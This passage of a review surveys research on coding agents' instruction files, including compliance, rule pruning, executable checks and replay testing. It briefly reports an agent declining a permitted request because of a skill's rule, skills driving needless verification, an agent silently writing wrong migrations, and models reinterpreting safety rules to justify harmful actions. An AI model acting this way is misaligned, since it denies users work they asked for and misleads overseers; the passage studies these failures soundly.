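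The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol. Without the rule, none of 60 runs used the form the rule called for. With the rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, all 60 used it and passed the tests. In four open-source projects, a similar rule raised the number of runs that both passed the tests and followed the convention from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

In a companion experiment, the researchers put the guidance in the request and included runs with no guidance. Of the 240 runs, 238 passed the hidden tests, so those results alone would suggest that the guidance had no effect. Compliance was much higher than the two-thirds McMillan measured for a rule requiring a comment on every function, probably because each run had only one new endpoint and the rule explicitly took precedence over the existing code.

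Ordinary benchmarks leave out many such conventions. Dang and colleagues took the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, another subset of SWE-bench, and turned their contributor documentation into 823 rules that a program can check. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, telling each agent where to find the documentation. The agents solved about 83% of the issues but violated 43.1% of the rules that applied. About half of the violations happened while the agent was working, for example when it ran the tests incorrectly, so they wouldn't be visible in the finished patch. Collecting the rules in one local file and telling the agents to read it raised compliance by 8.75% on average.

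*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) measured whether agents followed a repository's conventions and whether their code worked, using the same 121 tasks for both. In one run, Qwen 3.5 Flash extended a feature of Jinja, a tool for filling in web page templates. The patch passed all 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires.

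The researchers then built a system that extracts a project's conventions from its documentation and code, checks them against the repository and gives them to the agent. Compliance with contribution requirements rose by 32% to 45% compared with no added guidance, across DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models. The share of tasks with working code rose by 5.8 to 9.1 percentage points. That gain wasn't statistically significant for any of the three models, and because they all attempted the same tasks, the similar results are weaker evidence than three separate studies would be. The result is still more encouraging for generated guidance than Gloaguen and colleagues' was, possibly because the system checks each convention before the agent sees it.

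Some benefits might also appear only over months of work. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares repositories after their teams adopted coding agents. Development sped up whether or not a repository contained configuration for AI tools, but almost all of the decline in code quality occurred in repositories without it. This is a correlation, and teams that write instructions for their agents may also review code more carefully. The researchers mention engineering discipline as a possible explanation.

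### Results on newer models

The newest models in the three main studies are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and both vendors have since released stronger ones. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the three comparisons on models released since September 2026. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested the effect of stale lines on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but every run had an instruction file of some kind, so their test doesn't show how the models perform without one.

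The closest recent evidence is *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), which found in November that one rules file cut the hidden-test score of Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model changed by less than 2.5 points.

Better models also make it harder to measure whether instruction files help. An agent that solves 99% of the tasks without a file can gain at most one percentage point from having one, but its success rate can fall much further. Researchers will need to use harder tasks or score how well such agents follow the conventions that the file was written to enforce.

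## Whether copied rules distort an agent's judgment

A common worry about copied rules is that an agent will follow one where it makes no sense. Judgment here means choosing what the task needs when a rule doesn't fit. Neither success rates nor compliance rates measure this directly.

Researchers can test judgment by giving an agent a rule and a task where following the rule makes the result worse by an independent measure, such as whether the code passes its tests. An agent with good judgment will set the rule aside or ask about it. The experiment also needs tasks where the rule fits, because otherwise an agent that ignored every rule would get a perfect score.

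A rule can do harm by adding work the task doesn't need, by overriding what the user wants, or by replacing a better default. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a typo in a code comment. A rule to run the full test suite after every change adds needless work, and a rule against editing anything in the file's folder overrides the request. A rule that comments must follow a template may make the agent replace a clear sentence with a clumsy one.

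### Needless work and missed requirements

The largest collection of such failures concerns skills. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on two sets of benchmark tasks, with various skills and with none, and looked for cases where a skill made the outcome worse. They confirmed 307 cases. In 125, the agent failed a task that it had solved without the skill or with a similar one. In the other 182, it solved the task both times but used more tokens and took longer with the skill, with at least one of these measures more than doubling.

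Of the 182 expensive runs, 114 were expensive because the agent followed an excessive procedure. Most often it verified too much (67 cases) or built the solution in an overly elaborate way (30). The paper's sample skill ends with an instruction to run the full test suite and fix all failures before stopping, so an agent asked for a one-line change would also have to repair any tests that were already failing. But some of this extra work, like the extra testing that Gloaguen and colleagues observed, may have caught faults that the benchmark's tests miss.

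Of the 125 failed tasks, 86 failed because the agent omitted or got wrong a task requirement, such as a field or an output format. The skills were usually relevant to the topic but wrong for the task in some detail. This is some of the best evidence that standing guidance can override a request, as when the deadline rule led Claude Sonnet 5.5 to decline one.

These counts don't show how often skills do harm, because Dong and colleagues searched for harmful cases. In 87 of the 125 failures, the successful run used a different skill, so the failing skill may only have been less helpful than the other one. One of the two benchmarks gives a better idea of the rate, since its curated skills raised success on average but lowered it on 16 of 84 tasks.

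### When the rule is worse than the default

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein et al., 2026) tested whether agents would follow a written standard that calls for worse code. In each test project, a standards document required one practice and the working code did the opposite. In 39 trials, agents followed the document on every decision where the two conflicted, even when it required them to calculate money with floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors, and the existing code safely used whole cents.

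In a further comparison, the researchers scored 3,385 decisions by whether the agent chose the better practice. It did so 100% of the time with a correct standard, 33% with only the code as a guide, and 0% with a bad standard. Compared with code alone, a correct standard raised that rate by 67 percentage points and a bad one lowered it by 33, so on conventions like these, a team would benefit from written standards as long as more than about a third of them were correct.

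Claude Code was less obedient in Xu and Wu's experiment, which used the newer Sonnet 5.5. It usually followed the stale file, but did so in fewer than half of its choices about money or configuration. Codex made no such exceptions. Claude Code's exceptions may be a sign of judgment, since a rounding error in an invoice matters more than the wrong logging style.

An agent can also stop and report a problem. In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues removed facts that the task depended on. In all eight trials, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked. Codex with GPT-5 never reported this in its eight trials and wrote a wrong migration each time. These trials involved missing facts rather than bad rules, but they suggest that models differ widely in how readily they report problems.

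### The random-rules experiment

The researchers in those tests chose rules that fitted badly, but many copied rules are more generic, such as "write clear, readable code". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary rules in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They collected 679 rule files containing 25,532 rules from GitHub, then ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python bug fixes.

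Most tasks can't show whether rules help, because the agent nearly always solves them or nearly always fails. Zhang and colleagues therefore selected tasks that the agent solved between 30% and 70% of the time without rules. They used 58 of these for the main comparison and reported that rules made no difference on the tasks they screened out.

| Rules given to the agent | Tasks solved, of 58 | Success rate |
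|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 50.0% |
| Random | 37 | 63.8% |
| Chosen by experts | 37 | 63.8% |
| Popular | 35 | 60.3% |
| From a different domain | 34 | 58.6% |
| From the matching domain | 33 | 56.9% |
| In shuffled order | 33 | 56.9% |
| In their original file format | 33 | 56.9% |

Random and expert-chosen rules each raised the success rate by 13.8 points, or eight tasks. If rules made no difference on the benchmark's other 442 tasks, the gain over the whole benchmark would be 1.6 points.

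Even the eight-task gain is doubtful, because it is measured against a single attempt at each task without rules. For their next experiment, Zhang and colleagues averaged three rounds of attempts without rules and got a success rate of 60.3%. Against that average, random and expert-chosen rules gain only 3.5 points, popular rules gain nothing, and the other four sets do slightly worse.

None of the seven rule sets was individually significantly better than no rules. Zhang and colleagues instead rely on all seven beating the no-rules baseline, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent (0.5^7 = 0.008). But all seven were compared with the same baseline, so if it had scored low by chance, every set would have looked good.

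The second experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50, and the success rate stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding rules does no harm. The result also suggests that adding them does little good, since the range included zero rules. Success meant that the agent fixed the bug, so the result doesn't show that it followed all 50 rules.

### Priming and its rivals

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to priming. They think a list of sensible rules makes the model work more carefully, regardless of their content. That would explain why rules from the wrong domain did as well as matching ones. They suggest that comparing a full rules file with a single sentence such as "follow best practices" would be a sharper test, but they did not run it.

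A low baseline would explain the same results without any priming. Another possibility is that the content matters but is repetitive. If the random rules came from the same pool of GitHub files, they probably included plenty of advice about testing and keeping changes small, as the expert set did.

Studies of complete files also count against priming. Gloaguen and colleagues' generated files didn't help on SWE-bench Lite, as they should have if any reasonable set of rules made an agent more careful. Khatri found no clear benefit either, even though the three projects' files had scored "Good" or "Excellent" on a quality rubric. Both studies used different models from Zhang's, so they don't rule priming out.

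A milder version of the idea has some support. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that skills helped mostly by giving the agent a stable procedure to follow (65.7% of cases) and seldom by supplying a missing fact (4.5%). But a procedure is still part of a skill's content, and the skills could fail when they didn't suit the context.

### Prohibitions and positive directives

Zhang and colleagues advise developers to write prohibitions. This advice comes from a smaller test on 35 tasks, in which the agent had 18 expert-written rules and solved 65.7% of the tasks. The researchers then removed one rule at a time. If success fell without a rule, they concluded that the rule had been helping. These seven rules had the largest effects:

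| Rule | Effect on success | Tasks gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| Do not refactor unrelated code | +20.0 points | +7 |
| Do not install new dependencies | +8.6 | +3 |
| Do not modify unrelated files | +5.7 | +2 |
| Preserve backward compatibility | −8.6 | −3 |
| Handle relevant edge cases | −11.4 | −4 |
| Read the existing tests | −14.3 | −5 |
| Follow the existing code style | −14.3 | −5 |

The three helpful rules are all prohibitions, and Zhang and colleagues classify the four harmful ones as positive directives. The proposed reason is that a prohibition affects the agent only when it is about to make the mistake it forbids, while a directive adds an activity that competes with the task. The other 11 rules changed the result by at most one task each.

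The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximizing a reward. Developers sometimes add extra rewards to speed up the learning, but the system may then pursue those instead of the real goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed that one form of extra reward avoids this:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s* and *s′* are the situations before and after an action, *Φ* is a score for how promising a situation is, and *γ* is the rate at which later rewards lose value. Over a series of actions, the extra rewards cancel out, so they don't change which behavior is best. Zhang and colleagues liken prohibitions to this safe form and positive directives to a distorting reward. They call the comparison a metaphor, and it is a loose one, because a rule in a prompt adds no reward. The metaphor led them to expect performance to drop sharply as rules accumulated, but it didn't.

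The evidence for preferring prohibitions is weak. The table includes only rules with an effect of more than 5 points, and at a threshold of 10 points the pattern is no longer statistically significant. Only the ban on refactoring had a significant effect individually, and it wouldn't remain significant after correcting for the 18 rules tested. Two other prohibitions, one on unrequested documentation and one on changing the build configuration, each appeared to reduce the number of tasks completed by one.

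The result also depends on how the researchers labeled the rules. "Preserve backward compatibility" counts as a positive directive but means much the same as "do not break backward compatibility". Counting it as a prohibition raises the p-value for the pattern from 0.029 to about 0.14. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the same requirement worded both ways. When they gave the agent ten rules of a single type, rules about tools and process did best (63.8%), ahead of safety rules (60.3%), but the differences weren't significant.

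They also tried each of the 18 rules alone on 17 tasks that the agent had previously solved. The agent failed at least two tasks under 14 of the rules, and four tasks under each of the three worst. But it had also failed about 12% of these tasks when it simply tried them again. At that rate, chance alone would produce at least two failures for about 11 of the 18 rules and at least four for two or three of them. One of the three worst was the ban on new dependencies, which had seemed helpful as part of the full set.

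The full set of 18 expert rules didn't help on the 35 tasks either. The agent solved 23 with the rules and between 24 and 26 in each of five rounds without any. The experiments therefore don't show that ordinary rules improve or distort an agent's work. The ban on unrelated refactoring is the best candidate for a helpful rule, but bug-fixing tasks favor small changes, and the ban could get in the way on tasks that need broader ones.

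### Rules that name a command or path

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a rule's content strongly affects what models do. They selected rules that maintainers had added when revising skills and that named a specific command, path or identifier. A language model then wrote requests that needed those rules without mentioning them. On average, 16 open models used the required command or path in about 25% of answers with the old version of the skill and about 66% with the new version.

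Most of the gain came from new information. The new rule raised use of a command or path by 51 to 66 points, depending on the model, if the old skill didn't mention it, but by only about 8 points if it did. Adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect, which counts against priming, at least for this measure.

The effect was smaller when agents carried out the work. Across four agents and 80 tasks, the new version raised the share of runs with the required action by an average of 23 percentage points. Human judges assessed three agents without knowing which version each had used, and the share of results they rated correct was 10 points higher with the new version. For the strongest of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was 6 points and could be due to chance.

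The two studies are more compatible than they seem. Wang and colleagues built requests that needed a particular rule, while SWE-bench tasks seldom depend on anything in a random rules file. A rule can strongly affect the behavior it names without affecting whether an agent fixes an unrelated bug.

Wang and colleagues also came close to testing judgment directly. They wrote 260 requests that involved the same skills but did not need the new rule. Six models mostly distinguished these requests from those that needed it. They used the rule's command or path 2 to 6 points more often than before when the rule was not needed, and 38 to 45 points more often when it applied.

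The researchers estimate that about 25% of later changes in the relevant part of a project need the added rule (uncertainty range 14% to 40%). In 100 such changes, the rule would lead to about 10 more correct uses (25 × 0.41) and roughly two to five unnecessary ones (75 × 0.02 to 75 × 0.06). An unnecessary use may do no more than waste a command. These requests were also an easy test because the rule was irrelevant to them. An agent would find it harder to ignore a copied rule that seems relevant but names the wrong tool.

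The results may not apply well to typical copied rules. Jiang and Nam found that repeated lines were most common in general advice on model behavior, while Wang and colleagues tested only rules that name something concrete. Their selection also left out a disproportionate share of prohibitions and conditional rules, so their results can't show whether prohibitions work better. For the same reason that concrete rules help when they are right, they seem riskiest when they are wrong, as with pyflow's outdated test command.

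### Whether reasons help

An agent can better judge whether a rule fits if it knows what the rule is for. For example, an agent that knows the opshin compiler's full test suite is slow can skip it after a small fix and still decide to run it after changing code that the whole compiler depends on. If its instructions said only "never run the full test suite", the agent would have no basis for making that exception.

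In Zarzycki's census, 74.0% of rules come without a reason, although 82.9% of instruction sets give a reason for at least one rule. Only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence. About half (53.7%) state an exception to at least one rule, which can guide an agent even when the rule has no stated reason.

AI companies face a similar choice when they describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules with good judgment and sound values applied in context, and the company now puts more weight on judgment. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". The Decoder reports one of Anthropic's examples, a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. Training on that rule could lead a model to put following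 the rule ahead of helping the person. Anthropic keeps rigid rules for a few absolute prohibitions.

OpenAI made a similar change on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the company's guidance around five values so that models can use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update drops much of the detailed style guidance but keeps a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions.

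Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Reasons in an instruction file can have the same weakness. The reason in "Keep functions short because short functions are better" won't help an agent decide when a long function is justified.

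Fixed rules have advantages too. According to Anthropic, they are predictable, make violations easy to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. Anthropic also gives Claude specific guidelines and wants it to prioritize them over general helpfulness, because they often contain context the model lacks. Project files have a similar role when they record facts an agent couldn't guess.

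OpenAI has separately argued that it would be deciding moral questions for everyone if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. A team might similarly object to an agent that kept overruling the team's conventions.

The strongest practical argument for fixed rules in software projects is that programs can check them. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) turned most of the explicit, observable instructions it studied into scripts that check an agent's commits. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. A team can use a script to check whether agents follow "add a changelog entry", but not whether they follow "write a changelog entry when users would care".

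Training experiments give some support for explaining rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on documents about three versions of a behavioral guide. All three versions had the same five core rules. One had only those rules, one also explained the values behind each rule, and one instead added detailed subrules about as long in total as the explanations. Both additions reduced harmful behavior in later tests.

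The explanations did more than the subrules to prevent models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harmful actions. In one model, the rate of this failure was 20% with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the other, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

An explanation can also make a model apply a behavior more widely. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained on math solutions with the final answer in a box. The model mostly limited boxing to math. When the training text also stated a general policy of boxing final answers, the model was much more likely to box its answers to questions about gifts or facts. The researchers wanted the behavior to generalize this way, but a developer who copies a rule may not want that.

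These experiments changed the models themselves, whereas an instruction file only adds text to the context. No published study appears to have compared the same instruction-file rule with and without its reason on coding tasks. A copied reason may also be false in its new project, and the rule is still cargo-culted if nobody has checked whether the reason applies. But an agent can check a stated reason like "because we still support Python 3.8" against the project's configuration, which it can't do when a ban on newer syntax comes with no explanation.

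### Moving one rule between projects

The clearest way to test whether a copied rule distorts an agent's judgment would be to run the same agent with and without the rule in two codebases, one where the reason for the rule applies and one where it doesn't. No published study appears to have done this, so the evidence is only indirect.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave an agent rules from other domains. It solved 34 tasks with those rules and 33 with rules from the matching domain, so there is no sign that the mismatch did harm. But they swapped whole files and scored bug fixes, so their results can't show the effect of one badly fitting rule. Mohammadi and colleagues measured what happens when a rule conflicts with a codebase, as did Xu and Wu, but both teams created the conflicts themselves. Wang and colleagues used real rules and varied the request, but they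 tested each rule only in the project it came from.

Papermark's rule requiring `@trigger.dev/sdk/v3` would suit a test of whether copied rules distort an agent's judgment. The rule is right for a project that uses version 3 of the library but wrong for one that uses an older version. A program could check which import the agent wrote, but the test would also need to record whether the agent noticed the mismatch and told the developer.

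## Ways to keep instruction files short and correct

A maintainer who doesn't know why a rule is there can't tell whether it is safe to delete, which makes the usual advice to prune a long instruction file hard to follow. A team can record the reasons for its rules, or test what happens without them. It can also turn some rules into programs, load others only where they apply, and keep each rule in only one file.

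### Recording why a rule exists

Chakrabarti, whose field data linked the growth of instruction files to forgotten reasons for rules, also tested a remedy. Each rule gets a comment explaining why it exists, like the comments programmers write in code. Whoever maintains the list sees the comments, but software removes them before the working agent reads the rules.

Testing this required tasks for which the smallest sufficient set of rules was known. Chakrabarti made them from IFEval, a benchmark in which each request comes with explicit instructions, such as a number of sentences, and a program checks each one. He turned it around in four steps:

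1. Hide the instructions.
2. Keep the programs that check them.
3. Reduce the request to a vague objective, such as "draft a product announcement".
4. Have a model, the maintainer, rebuild the missing instructions by trial and error.

In each round, a second model answered a task under the current rules, and the programs checked the answer against two of the hidden requirements. If the answer failed, the maintainer saw only a general complaint, such as "the response has the wrong number of sentences", and could then add or delete rules. Each round had a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds, so the comments were its only record of what previous maintainers had tried.

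Excess size is the percentage by which the number of rules exceeds the number of original instructions, so a list three times as long as the original has an excess of 200%. The original instructions averaged 2.2 per task and were close to minimal, since only 17.3% of them turned out to be unnecessary when Chakrabarti removed them one at a time.

After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the lists without comments averaged 6.6 rules, an excess size of 211.3%, while those with comments averaged 2.2 rules, an excess size of 1.4%. The comments made the lists much shorter, but both kinds of list met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, compared with 85.6% for the original instructions.

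The comments had to follow a fixed form, stating the failure that prompted the rule, a guess about the requirement, what would disprove the guess, and which guesses earlier maintainers had ruled out. In a shorter experiment, free-form notes left an excess of 83.6%, almost the same as with no comments (84.1%), while the fixed form reduced it to −6.0%. A similar comment in a real project might read, "Added after the agent edited the generated API client twice. Delete once the build regenerates the client."

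Chakrabarti also tried showing the comments to the working model. The lists ended up longer, with an excess of 28.5% instead of −0.1%, and the model didn't meet any more of the requirements. But these were mostly formatting requirements that don't call for judgment, so a short reason may still help an agent decide when a rule applies. A team could keep that reason in the rule and put the history of failed attempts in the comment.

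The experiment was much simpler than maintaining a real file. Each task needed only two or three rules, the requirements never changed, and feedback came every round. Chakrabarti ran the 51-round version once and didn't test rules for rare situations or changes of model.

A small test on real repositories used 11 instruction files that their maintainers had later cut drastically. Claude Opus 5.5 read each project's history up to the cut and wrote a comment for every rule. Claude Sonnet 5 then pruned each file both with and without the comments. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 37 real tasks under each version, and two other models judged whether it followed the rules that applied.

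| Version of the file | Average number of rules | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the maintainers' rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Satisfaction is the share of applicable rules in the maintainers' rewritten file that the model followed. Pruning with comments scored 6.6 points higher than pruning without them, a statistically significant difference. It scored only 2.1 points higher than the unpruned file, and Chakrabarti reports no test of that difference.

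Pruning without comments removed about seven of 111 rules, yet satisfaction fell as much as it did after the rewrite, which removed 84. The seven rules may have been unusually important, but each file was pruned only once, so the drop could also be due to chance. Haiku saw at most four source files and wrote a single answer, so the test doesn't show how an agent would behave over a whole session.

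Comments don't burden the working agent, because it never reads them, but they take up the maintainer's time or tokens. In a related test on coding conventions, a maintainer that wrote and read comments used 5,700 tokens per round, compared with 2,900 without them.

### Replacing written rules with executable checks

An executable check doesn't depend on the model following the rule, but somebody has to write it. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automates that step. A language model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense by itself. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. Another model then writes a Python program to check whether the rule is followed.

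ContextCov uses different checks for different kinds of rules. For example, VS Code's instruction file bans `npm run compile`, so ContextCov intercepts that command and returns an error that quotes the rule. It checks style rules by analyzing the code's syntax and architecture rules by mapping which modules import which.

Sharma tested this with GPT-5.2 on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. With AGENTS.md in the prompt and no checks, 67.0% of the final patches had no violations. When the checks reported violations to the agent, for up to five rounds, 88.3% had none. The share of tasks solved rose from 53.0% to 57.3%, and the average time per task rose from 328 to 422 seconds.

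The compliance figures are biased toward ContextCov because the same checks provided the feedback and scored the result. When a separate model reviewed the final patches against AGENTS.md, it found no violations in 30.1% of those made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made without it. Sharma thinks the model was flagging other things, which is plausible given how many patches it rejected, but no independent measure confirms the 21-point gain. Sharma also generated the AGENTS.md files, partly from the projects' linter settings, so they probably contained more checkable rules than most AGENTS.md files do.

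Automatic checks also raise false alarms. ContextCov flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code, and human reviewers judged 82.81% of a sample to be real, so about one in six was wrong. Some false alarms occur because ContextCov is deliberately strict about ambiguous rules. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" as a ban on npm, yarn and bun everywhere, even if the author meant only one folder.

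Handwritten checks have the same problem, and they can also miss violations. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a hook that blocked dangerous commands by matching their text. It stopped a harmless edit because the commit message quoted a forbidden command. It also missed `git reset --hard` when an option came between `git` and `reset`.

Some rules can't be checked by an ordinary program. For example, VS Code's instruction file forbids using another component's storage keys to change that component, and enforcing this requires understanding which component owns the data. For such rules, ContextCov uses a language model to assess the change and issues a warning instead of blocking it. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that turns developers' corrections into lasting rules. If the system can't validate a check for a clear rule, it keeps the rule as written guidance. If the rule's meaning is ambiguous,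 the system leaves it inactive, so the agent never sees it.

Another approach is to make the agent show that it followed each rule. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches rules to the steps of an agent's plan and doesn't let the agent finish a step until it submits evidence, such as the relevant code or a unit test. In 36 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, full use of the system raised the share of rules followed from 51% to 80%. Compliance rose most for rules about process, such as asking before installing a package, from 35% to 87%. For rules about the code itself, it rose from 59% to 75%.

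The system used about four times as many tokens as ordinary sessions, which is a lot for a routine change. Each task ran only once per setup, although two people graded the results independently and agreed closely. The researchers traced many of the remaining failures to ambiguous or incomplete rules, which more enforcement wouldn't fix.

A check shortens an instruction file only if the team then deletes the written rule, which Sharma doesn't report testing. Cai and colleagues recommend leaving formatting to tools such as Prettier and ESLint. But code style accounted for only 5.57% of the 7,310 rules they collected, so moving all of it to a linter would barely shorten a typical file.

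### Loading rules only where they apply

A team can also move a rule out of the main file and have the harness load it only for a certain folder or task. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) tested this with a tool that writes rules and skills from a developer's corrections and keeps those that help. The test project was artificial and had four conventions that Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke. Every rule and skill the tool kept was tied to particular files, so none of their text loaded at startup. On new tasks involving the conventions, the agent's success rate was 55 percentage points higher than with no rules or skills.

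This shows that scoped rules can work, but not that they work better than the same rules in the main file. In the closest comparison, a single run, the scoped rules did 11.1 points better than the project's contribution guide placed in CLAUDE.md, but the uncertainty range reached zero and the wording also differed. The benefit also depended on the model. One run's rules and skills raised Haiku's success rate by 66.7 points but Claude Sonnet 5's by only 5.6, a gain that could be due to chance.

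Path-scoped rules load automatically, but the agent has to decide to open a skill. Haiku opened a skill in 28 of 66 attempts when the skill was listed only for matching files, and in none of 198 when it was listed all the time. A team that moves an important rule into a skill may therefore find that the agent never reads it. Other models may open skills more often, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 opened the skill with the deadline rule in all six of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's estimation runs.

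Scoped loading can also hide growth instead of stopping it. After Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped the length of his AGENTS.md, the text moved into skills and subdirectories. A team that uses scoped files should therefore count the words in all of them, not just the main file. It should also audit them together, because a stale rule in a rarely used folder can go unnoticed for months.

### Keeping one source file

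If a project has both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md with separate content, the team can merge them into one file, preferably AGENTS.md because more tools read it. Claude Code now loads AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md, and a team that still needs a CLAUDE.md can import AGENTS.md into it with a single line.

When merging the files, a maintainer has to find out which version is right wherever they differ, for example by checking whether Dawarich is configured for Prettier or Biome. Simply joining the files would give every agent both of the conflicting instructions, whereas before each agent saw only one.

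The case for keeping one instruction file is mostly logical. Two files can't disagree about a command that only one of them contains, though that file can still contradict itself. No published study has measured whether projects with one file have fewer errors than projects with two. One file can probably serve models from different vendors, since Gemini 3.8 Flash followed Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's rules, developed mainly with Claude, in the two scenarios he replayed on it.

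The main drawback of a shared file is that every model gets the same text, even where a vendor's advice differs between models, as Anthropic's does on verification for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The few rules that suit only one tool can stay in that tool's own file, as long as they don't repeat anything in the shared one.

### Removing a rule and replaying the task

The most direct way to test whether a project still needs a rule is to remove the rule and repeat the task that led someone to write it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this by hand, and Giampieri's tool does it automatically. The two methods can be combined into one protocol.

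Suppose a team added the rule "Use the shared `formatDate` helper" after an older model wrote its own date function for a billing page. The team has since changed models.

1. Find the original task through the commit that added the rule, and choose two other past tasks where the rule applies.
2. Write a script for each task that tests whether the feature works and whether the new code uses the helper. The script must fail on the starting code and pass on the accepted solution.
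3. Make two copies of the project as it was before each task. Put the current instruction file in one and the same file without the rule in the other. Remove later commits from both, and set the clock to the date of the task so that old deadlines don't look urgent.
4. Run each task three times in each copy, alternating between them and using the same model version throughout. With three tasks, that makes 18 sessions.
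5. Check the logs to confirm that the rule reached the model in the copy that contains it.
6. Compare the results task by task.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A task passes less often without the rule | Keep the rule |
| The rule never loaded, or the situation it covers never arose | Keep the rule and mark it as untested |
| A session or script broke for an unrelated reason | Repeat the comparison |
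| No task passes less often without the rule | Run the original task six more times without it, and delete the rule if all six pass |

Giampieri stops after three runs per task, which can easily miss an occasional mistake. With nine runs, the chance of missing a mistake that happens in 30% of runs falls to 4% (0.7^9). Getting that chance below 5% takes five runs for a mistake that happens in half of runs and 29 for one that happens in a tenth.

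Random failures can also make a useless rule look necessary. If the agent fails 3% of the time for unrelated reasons, about a quarter of nine-run tests will include at least one failure (1 − 0.97^9). The script should therefore report separately whether the feature works and whether the code uses the helper.

Giampieri measured the same set of rules and skills twice on the same tasks, and the scores differed by 3.3 points, which shows how much noise to expect. The tool reached the expected verdict on six of eight items, but on only two of the four that Giampieri had planted to test it. In one case, it kept a useless skill that the agent never opened, because two tasks happened to pass less often without it. Both errors left text in place, which is safer than wrongly removing it.

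The comparison can also show that a rule does harm. *SkillCycle* (2026) gives an example from an agent that does simulated household tasks. In paired runs of tasks that involved placing two objects in one location, the agent succeeded 15 times without a certain rule and nine times with it. In one failed run with the rule, the agent delivered a tissue box and immediately picked it up again. The system dropped the rule.

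On Gloaguen and colleagues' new tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of $1.15 per session without an instruction file. At that rate, the protocol's 24 sessions for one rule would cost about $28. Testing all 39 rules in a median file from Chakrabarti's data would cost about $1,080, plus the time to write the scripts. It makes sense to start with the rules that look most doubtful, especially after a change of model. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests recording the model version that prompted each rule and a date for retesting it, so the team knows which rules to check.

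### Whether updating rules raises compliance

Correcting a rule is often better than deleting it. Cai and colleagues found that compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13% after developers added or changed 160 rules, though the updates may not have caused all of the increase. Compliance was highest, at 76.03%, in the commit that changed the rule, and had fallen to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits afterward. This is what would happen if developers fixed the code by hand while editing the rule. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that possibility and don't claim causation. They suggest that the later decline comes from rules going stale and contexts becoming more crowded.

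A project decision could also have changed both the rule and the code. Compliance with dependency management rules rose from 33.33% to 98.15%, but a team that switches package managers will change its files whether or not an agent reads the new rule. Developers also tend to write a rule just after someone has broken it, when compliance is unusually low and likely to recover anyway.

Some of the effect is probably real, because adding a rule clearly changed agents' behavior in Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiment. To estimate how much of it is real, researchers would need to compare these projects with similar ones that made the same code changes without updating a rule. The 160 rules were also unusually easy to check, so the result may not apply to broader advice.

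### Rules that need a person's decision

Replay is a poor test for rules against rare but serious mistakes. If an agent without the rule would delete unsaved work once in 1,000 sessions, a replay of 18 sessions would show no deletions 98% of the time (0.999^18). Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay of the hook against `git reset --hard` was inconclusive for this reason.

Chakrabarti warns that a system that deletes rules automatically will sometimes remove one whose reason was valid, and recommends keeping a person involved and excluding safety-related rules altogether. In a software project, that should cover at least rules about:

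- deleting data or rewriting version history
- passwords, keys and personal information
- access permissions and security checks
- changes to live systems, including database migrations
- legal obligations, such as software licenses

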